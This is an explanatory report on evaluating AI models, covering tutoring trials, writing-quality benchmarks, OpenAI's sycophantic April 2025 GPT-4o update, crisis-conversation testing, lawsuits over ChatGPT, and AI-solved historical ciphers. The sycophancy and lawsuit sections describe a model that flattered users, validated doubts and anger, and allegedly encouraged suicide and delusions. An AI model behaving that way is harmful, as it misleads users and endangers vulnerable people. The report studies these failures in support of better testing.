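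Much of the difference from the results in Turkey probably comes from what students asked for. Of the undergraduates who used AI, 61% used it only to help them with their work, mostly by explaining concepts, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. The students in Turkey who used GPT Base mostly asked for the answer. The tasks may have encouraged this, because a maths problem has one answer to copy, while an essay on gene editing requires at least some reading.

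### Do tests of tutoring predict learning?

A developer can't run a term-long trial before every release, so researchers have built quicker tests. Northcutt and colleagues describe one, TutorBench, in which experts write conversations with imaginary students, a model writes the next reply, and another model grades it against a rubric written for that conversation. Another, INSIDE, simulates students' attempts at programming. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) also uses language models to rate tutors' behaviour, but notes that developers still have to measure how real students perform.

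StudentBench is unusual in rating the same AI tutors both on their teaching and on what students learned. Fifty-one expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems in 2,028 pairs. The researchers rated the conversations on six fixed criteria, such as whether the tutor asked the student to explain something. Anthropic's models did especially well on these ratings, but some models with poor ratings produced learning gains equivalent to a human tutor's. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, also matched the human tutors' learning gains, for about seven cents per session.

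The ratings may have missed a more important factor, which is how quickly the tutor replies. In the maths section, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. A panel reading lesson plans can't see how long a student waits for a reply. But these are correlations, and they weren't significant in the verbal section. The conversation score is also crude, because a tutor gets full credit for a behaviour that occurs once in an hour.

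However, it is too early to dismiss the expert ratings, because the trial could easily have missed a real but modest advantage for the highest-rated models. Students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and each AI tutor taught roughly 160 sessions. Two tutors would therefore have to differ by about 3.5 points, more than half the total benefit of AI tutoring, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. There is currently little evidence either way on whether a model with a higher tutoring score will teach people more.

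### Short-term gains and lasting ones

Passing an unaided test straight after a lesson is better evidence of learning than finishing the homework with a chatbot, but students may forget the material within days. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term "temporal collapse" for treating short-term or AI-assisted performance as lasting ability. They want companies that sell educational AI to report what students can do without the AI weeks or months later. Their review of 28 cases across several fields is weaker than this recommendation. Some of the education cases raise plausible concerns, such as that AI summaries remove the effort of recalling a text, but don't include a trial that measured a loss.

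Mondal and Bhardwaj define an AI system's usefulness as a change in what a person can do:

usefulness = ability after using the system − ability before

For lasting learning, "before" means before the person first used the system. On its own, this formula overstates AI's contribution. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students without AI improved by 1.02 SD in a single session by studying. Those with AI gained about 0.28 SD more, so the formula would attribute all 1.30 SD to AI, over four times its real contribution. At a later stage of their method, Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend comparing people with and without AI, which is necessary to separate AI's effect from that of studying.

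Few trials have waited long enough to test for lasting gains. The Turkish exam and the StudentBench test both came straight after the AI session. Contractor and Reyes tested their students again a week later, and the AI group was 0.21 SD ahead (p = 0.068), so some of the gain probably lasted. The students who had AI do the work are the clearest example of temporal collapse. Their first essays scored 1.50 SD above the control group's, but those they wrote a week later without AI scored 0.14 SD below. There were probably only about seven such students, and they chose to use AI that way, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. Li and colleagues' exams covered a whole term's work but didn't test what students remembered afterwards.

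In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), who work for McGraw Hill, used ten years of records of ordinary study from ALEKS, the company's online maths program. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from the word problems fell by 26.9%. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

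Cosyn and Kurd-Misto report that students learned less as well as spending less time, which suggests they were not just learning faster. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so its evidence is weaker than a trial's. But any explanation other than AI use would have to account for why results changed so much more for word problems than for graphs, and hardly changed for the youngest pupils.

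### Study modes

Developers have responded to students' use of chatbots by adding settings that guide the user towards an answer. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT in July, and Google Guided Learning for Gemini in August. According to FutureEd, Anthropic reported that many college students appeared to use AI to obtain answers. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) concluded that general chatbots without such guidance can harm critical thinking.

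The evidence for study modes is mostly indirect. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using the same AI tool more actively, for example by withholding answers or making them take notes. Test scores rose in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the fifth, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led learners to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise exam scores.

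These gains are usually measured against a plain chatbot, which is a low standard if that chatbot does harm. The Turkish experiment counts as one of the four successes, with a gain of 0.18 SD, because students who used GPT Tutor did better in the exam than those who used GPT Base, though no better than students with a textbook.

Students can also switch a study mode off. The Turkish students could open only the chatbot assigned to their class, and a teacher and an assistant enforced this. At home, a student with homework due in the morning can return to the ordinary chat and ask for the answers, and the students who most need the safeguards may be the most likely to do so.

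By the end of 2025, Google had also built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models, so teaching was now a use it had optimised them for. This could help students who never turn on a special mode. But someone who asks Gemini for a line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 may be a student who needs a hint or an engineer who needs the equation, and the model often has only the question to judge from.

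## Comparisons of writing quality

No exam shows whether a model writes well. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and users soon complained that it wrote worse than GPT-4.5, released that February. At a developer town hall on 26 January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about feedback that the new model's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read". "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

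The launch materials for GPT-5.2 fit that account. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) ends with 40 rows of scores, covering professional tasks, coding, factual accuracy, long documents, images, software tools, academic subjects and abstract puzzles. None of them measures the quality of prose. The closest is GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of those comparisons. But the work consists of things like spreadsheets, schedules and sales presentations, and a judge may reasonably overlook clumsy sentences in a spreadsheet if the figures are correct. The page lists technical writing among the improvements in GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, but gives no score for it.

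A prose test might have missed the problem anyway, because the tables compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, whereas the complaint was about GPT-4.5. OpenAI had presented that model differently, naming writing as a strength in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) and reporting how often human testers preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* gives these rates as 56.8% to 63.2%, depending on the type of query.

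The evidence that GPT-5.2 wrote worse is still fairly weak. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes weeks of feedback that the prose had become less fluid, but gives neither a count of complaints nor a blind comparison. Altman's admission is the best evidence, because a chief executive has little reason to invent a fault in a new product.

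### Whether later models recovered

Altman hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) made the first claim of improvement, calling the new model "a stronger writing partner". Its evidence is two short poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last round. GPT-5.2 Instant's poem names the emotion ("the tenderness of leaving"), while GPT-5.3 Instant's describes a chipped blue rail and a dog waiting at a gate, and ends with a mailbox emoji. Many readers would probably still prefer the second. But OpenAI chose the example, and it compared the new model with GPT-5.2 Instant, not with GPT-4.5.

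In the same announcement, OpenAI gives figures for factual accuracy, such as a 26.8% fall in the rate of false statements on high-stakes questions when the model can search the web. It says that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) reports that users had also complained that earlier versions sounded "stiff", but a model could become less stiff without getting better at writing long reports. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has no confirmed writing result either. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but one pair of poems isn't enough evidence to show that it has.

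### How votes become a ranking

One way to compare prose without defining good writing is to show people two answers, hide which model wrote each, and ask which they prefer. Chatbot Arena, a public website, does this with volunteers and has a category for creative writing. To turn such votes into a ranking, statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

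Suppose three models have strengths of 9, 6 and 4, and each pair gets 100 votes. The middle column shows the expected results. The last column shows the expected results if B starts writing longer answers of the same quality and a fifth of voters always choose the longer answer.

| Pair | Votes at first | Votes once B writes at length |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 48–52 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 68–32 |
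| A against C | 69–31 | 69–31 |

Suppose models A, B and C are compared in pairs, with 100 votes per pair, and A has 129 wins, B has 100 and C has 71. If B then writes longer replies and a fifth of voters always choose the longer reply, B has 120 wins and A has 117, so B takes first place although its writing hasn't improved. A model that calls every draft wonderful gets the same boost if a fifth of voters choose whichever reply praises their draft. Users' ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025. A leaderboard can estimate the effect of length and subtract it, since words are easy to count, but flattery is harder to measure.

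A high rank can be hard to interpret. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that xAI's Grok-3 tied for first place in coding, maths and creative writing. The model may have been good at all three, or voters may have liked something its answers had in common, such as their layout.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Comparisons of writing quality can give opposite results depending on who votes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing. Each task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers and the models got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of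 what should happen in the excerpt.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had been asked to recreate. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing which were AI-written. The writers never judged their own work.

| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt | Trained writers | Other readers |
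|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o: better written | 58% | 70% |

The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned GPT-4o, and those for the prompted models can be calculated from its odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so it equals the square of the ordinary odds and is easy to misread. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human text over the prompted models' text, but the writers chose the human excerpt about two and a half to three times as often as the AI one.

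A developer that relied on ordinary readers would have concluded that prompted models already wrote slightly better than trained writers, while one that relied on the trained writers would have concluded that the models wrote much worse. The ordinary readers also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts, so an average of 57% can hide very different tastes. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

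The writers' greater agreement doesn't prove them right, since people who have taken similar courses may have learned to dislike the same things, such as clichés. Among these writers, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable a prompted excerpt was as AI text and how often they rejected it, but almost none of that link after fine-tuning. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

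The fine-tuning result rests on 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each paired with three human ones, and it describes a specialised model that few ChatGPT users will ever encounter. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. Judging by its 28 writers, 50 authors and three models, it appears to describe the same contest, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Its percentages may be more extreme because it counts each pair once, by majority vote. In interviews, some of the writers said that preferring the AI's text had made them doubt their own idea of good writing.

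Other readers may also like AI prose outside this experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. But the quiz takers were self-selected, and they read short literary passages, whereas writing requests to ChatGPT usually involve text the user has supplied. For a cover letter, the recruiter's opinion matters most, and none of these experiments included recruiters.

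### Rubrics and automated graders

Panels of trained writers are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid theirs $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, and a developer may want to compare thousands of answers a day. Grading with a rubric is cheaper. A grader can easily check whether a story mentions a lighthouse and stays in the first person, but it is harder to write a rubric item for whether the sentences belong together.

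Training a model to satisfy a rubric can make its prose worse. *RISE-RL* (2026) describes two ways of training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on rubrics. The ordinary method made the model's creative writing less coherent and worse in style. The second method also gave the model selective guidance from the rubric during training, and the model improved on every measure of quality. Training on rubrics therefore doesn't have to damage prose, but a higher rubric score doesn't guarantee better writing.

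Many researchers instead ask another language model for an overall judgement. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, using 100 human stories from a public collection and 100 stories by five language models. People and a model judge rated every story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written it.

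| Average rating | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two sets, except that the AI stories seemed more elaborate and more authentic to them. The model judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so a developer could not have used its scores to choose the most creative of the five models.

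The judge was also poor at predicting which human-written stories people liked. Its rankings agreed best with theirs on elaboration (0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1), which partly reflects length and detail. Agreement was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Simpler measures did no better. The Creativity Index, which scores how far a text departs from existing writing, had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's creativity ratings.

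### Sameness across many texts

Each of these methods grades one text, or one pair, at a time. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a metaphor about time to use in a wedding speech. One model compares time to a river for all of them, and graders who each read a single speech give it 8 out of 10. Another model writes 1,000 different metaphors, a few of them weak, and averages 7.5. The first model ranks higher because an average of separate grades does not measure how similar the texts are to one another. Replacing every answer with a copy of the highest-scoring one would raise the average. Each couple is also happy with their speech, but people who see many of the texts notice the repetition, such as a photographer who attends fifty weddings or, with cover letters, a recruiter who reads 200 of them.

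Detecting sameness requires comparing many answers to the same request. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They used a program that turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers, then measured the similarity of the lists on a scale where 1 means identical.

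For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity to one another above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, beginning "Empower Your Journey". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of iPhone cases. A user who asks a second model for a new idea may therefore get much the same one.

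These scores are hard to interpret. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the original answers. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

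Some sameness remains after this correction. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also acknowledges that unrelated requests are only a reference for the scale, not a proper baseline.

Labelling the ideas directly gives a clearer picture than a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, then used another model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, compared with 90.2% in the original study's data. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so these figures exaggerate the general problem.

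People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the paid participants had answered using a language model. There is good evidence that models repeat themselves, but without reliable human answers, there isn't good evidence that they do so more than people.

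Rewording a request makes answers somewhat more varied. When the prompt told a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Training can increase variety too. *RISE-RL* judged six answers to each prompt together and found that its improved version of Qwen3-4B gave answers 5.8% more varied than the original's.

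### Did training on checkable tasks harm the prose?

Training on maths and code may have damaged GPT-5.2's prose, or OpenAI may have done less to improve its writing. In the first case, developers would have to trade writing against reasoning, whereas in the second they would only need to work more on writing.

If training for reasoning damages writing, models trained this way should write worse prose. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared versions of the same open models. Each model was given a *New Yorker* story up to a certain point and wrote the next sentence. Sui then measured how surprising the author's real sentence was to the model, compared with the model's own. A ratio of 2 means the author's sentence was twice as surprising.

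| Model | After pre-training only | Trained to follow instructions | Trained for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |

Further training made all three models more predictable relative to the author. But the reasoning versions were less predictable than the instruction-following versions for two models and about as predictable for the third. This suggests that training on checkable tasks isn't the main cause, although the instruction-following versions may also have had some of that training. Two other families, Llama and Mistral, showed no significant change after instruction training, so the effect isn't inevitable.

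Predictability is also only loosely related to quality. A model predicts its own sentences better than someone else's, which partly explains why even the pre-trained versions have ratios above 2. Sui found that less predictable text got higher quality scores, but the correlations were only about 0.1, and the scores came from an automated grader.

The experiments on transfer between fields don't settle the question either, since maths training improved conversation in one small model and weakened instruction-following in another. Neither experiment had people judge the prose.

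Neglect is the better supported explanation. Altman described it, and several experiments show that prose improves when developers work on it directly. Trained writers usually rejected the output of a group of models that included GPT-4o, but they slightly preferred the output of a fine-tuned GPT-4o to their peers' writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) first trains a judge model to compare two pieces of creative writing, then uses its verdicts as the reward for training a writing model. Maths doesn't require this extra step, and any bias in the judge will pass into the writing model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable checker tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, and tries to solve this by learning a reward that recognises expert writing. A company short of staff and computing power could easily put off such work.

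Neglect alone would explain why writing failed to improve, but not why it got worse. A change of base model may have contributed. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest chat model at its release, and OpenAI attributed its strengths to larger-scale pre-training. It was expensive to run and answered without reasoning first. If GPT-5.2 started from a smaller or different base, users could have lost some of GPT-4.5's fluency even if training on code did no harm. OpenAI didn't identify GPT-5.2's base model on its launch page.

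OpenAI is therefore more likely to have neglected writing than to have damaged it by training on maths and coding, but damage remains possible. To find out which happened, OpenAI would need to train two copies of one model on the same writing data, train only one of them on the maths and coding tasks as well, and have readers compare their prose without knowing which copy wrote which.

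## Failures and abilities discovered after release

OpenAI has published little about what went wrong with GPT-5.2's prose, but it explained an earlier failure in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later OpenAI described how this had happened and why its checks had missed it.

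### How separate improvements added up to flattery

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

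Each change looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. With hypothetical scores, the main signal could give an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted average, which is the flattering one once users' ratings carry more than a third of the weight.

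| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two changes each move 20% of the weight towards signals that favour agreement, either is harmless alone, but together they give flattery a higher reward than the alternative reply.

OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and its explanation is provisional. It also suspected that the memory feature contributed. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. To find out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them, and it doesn't report doing so in its account.

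### What the checks found before launch

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, especially the tests of behaviour |
| Live test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
| Safety tests | No separate result published, but OpenAI runs these before a live test |
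| Test for sycophancy | None |

The hands-on testers did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI chose to rely on good test results despite a few testers' vague unease, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated and live tests over the people who had used the model.

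That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, one correct warning means little. A specific test would have helped more, and one is easy to devise. A tester could show the model the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its assessments. OpenAI could therefore have detected the sycophancy before release, though a live test of what users liked was unlikely to reveal it, so it was not a blind spot in the strict sense.

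Ordinary use exposed the problem within days. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so the earliest complaints probably weren't a reaction to publicity.

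OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' judgement even when the live test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

### Personal advice becomes something OpenAI tests

One of OpenAI's main lessons was that it had to take more care over deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus and is still a small share of messages. Its safety tests already covered suicide, but it had no standard test for users who were losing touch with reality or giving up friends for the chatbot.

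OpenAI changed the product first. In September 2025, ChatGPT began passing some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which OpenAI said applied its safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) also describes plans to strengthen protections for teenagers and let users add trusted contacts.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced the change, does not say what score would stop a release. The automated scores below come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject.

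| Share of replies that followed the guidelines | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe mental-health symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The August scores suggest that OpenAI had released a model with serious weaknesses less than four months after the sycophancy episode. The model scored lowest on a subject that OpenAI's standard tests had not covered, while its initial scores on suicide and self-harm, which the tests had covered, were much higher.

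But the size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad replies. Suppose two models each mishandle a random 10% of conversations. On a test made up entirely of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI doesn't say which model's failures guided its choice, though it warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use.

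Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. This was a smaller improvement than the 61% to 94% found in automated tests, but those tests compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, and they would have agreed on 50% if they had called half the replies undesirable at random. They came from a network whose members had written ideal replies for OpenAI, so some may have been judging the model against their own examples.

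OpenAI also wrote a set of long conversations in which earlier models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. Long conversations need a separate test because a model that responds well to one alarming message may still respond badly after an hour of pressure.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis in a given week:

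- Possible signs of psychosis or mania: 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages.
- Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent: 0.15% of users. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.
- Possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first figure to 560,000 people and the figure for suicidal planning to 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

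Rare events are hard to count, even with a good detector. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 560 of them but wrongly flags 500 of the other 999,300. It classifies 99.95% of the unaffected users correctly, yet it reports 1,060 cases instead of 700, and nearly half of the reported cases are mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't give its detector's error rates.

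Even an exact count wouldn't show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. In any group of 800 million people, many will be in crisis in a given week, and some will tell a chatbot because nobody else is awake to talk to. But the figures do show how many people bad replies could reach. If ChatGPT mishandled 1% of the 1.2 million, 12,000 people a week would be affected.

### What the lawsuits allege, and what courts have decided

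Several families have sued OpenAI over the deaths of relatives. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT went from helping their son with homework to encouraging his plans to kill himself. Courthouse News quotes their claim that it continually validated whatever he expressed, which would be a dangerous form of sycophancy. OpenAI has filed papers disputing the allegations, according to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's summary of the case.

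In another case, police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that his mother's estate alleges ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. The chatbot's role is an allegation that the police statement does not cover.

The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped 12 cases from across California because they were complex and suited to joint handling (*Order Re*). He made no finding about what ChatGPT had done. A federal judge has allowed a separate suit over the Soelberg killing to run alongside the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

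In August the San Francisco court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of the lawsuits do not concern deaths. Of the eight cases in the original request to group them, five concerned someone who had died, and living people brought the other three over harm to themselves.

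A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to show that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. The families also allege negligence, and pre-release testing matters most to that claim, because a court would ask which tests a reasonably careful company would have run. Under either theory, the families must prove that ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

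*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes broader claims by state governments. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. The states accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, and of rushing out models with too little safety testing. They also treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep people using ChatGPT and make them dependent on it. OpenAI's account of the April update supports part of this, since the company trained on users' approval and launched the update partly because users liked the result. The account doesn't show that anyone intended to create dependence.

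### Warnings after release, and a subject already tested

Some lawsuits allege that OpenAI had warnings while people were using its product. Families of people injured or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have filed seven suits. Michigan Public (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after the shooter's account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". If that is true, monitoring worked but the company failed to respond properly, and a better benchmark would not have prevented that. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

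Testing a model on a subject also doesn't cover every request within it. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death earlier that year, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). By then OpenAI had been grading its models' health answers against doctors' rubrics for more than a year, but an average score may not show whether the tests included this kind of question.

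### Old ciphers and new users

People also discover abilities after release. In 1809 Napoleon ordered a coded letter sent to one of his generals, and nobody read it again for more than 200 years. Carter Church, an AI engineer, deciphered it in six hours with GPT-6 Astra. Its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of French and allied troops, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Church said he had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period.

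Other people have solved dozens more historical ciphers with general-purpose models, including Anthropic's. Church had consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo said that people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

Solutions like these are fairly easy to check. If a writer moves each letter three places along the alphabet, PARIS becomes SDULV, and only one of the 25 ways to shift it back gives a recognisable word. A military cipher can be much harder, because a symbol may stand for a syllable or a whole word, but the right key must still produce a message that makes sense throughout. Checking is especially important with a language model, which could easily invent a plausible letter about troop movements. An invented letter would not match the symbols if someone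 applied the key consistently.

Like the maths and programming problems that developers train their models on, code-breaking has answers that can be checked. The ability may therefore be a by-product of that training, though nobody has shown this. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed cybersecurity among the model's strengths, but that is a different skill from deciphering Napoleonic code. AFP doesn't say whether OpenAI had tried historical ciphers before release. The public evidence shows that users found the ability, but OpenAI may already have known about it.

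Some of the success may also reflect patience more than unusual skill. Church thinks AI mostly brings "persistence", and says that many such ciphers sit untouched because historians have more important problems. A cipher may therefore be unsolved without being difficult. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant material to help a model solve them.

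### What a case can establish

One confirmed case is enough to show that something can happen. A single correctly deciphered letter proves that a person with little training can break at least one old cipher with GPT-6 Astra. An authentic transcript of ChatGPT encouraging a delusion proves that the model can do so, whatever its average score on a safety test. Doctors use case reports similarly, to notice possible side effects that larger studies can then investigate.

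Estimating how often models solve ciphers requires counting failures as well as successes. Tomokiyo's list is unusually helpful because it predates the new models and includes ciphers that remain unsolved. But it doesn't record how many people tried each cipher, how many attempts they made or how much they helped the model. More people probably joined in after the first solutions appeared, so the rush of solutions since September may partly reflect greater interest.

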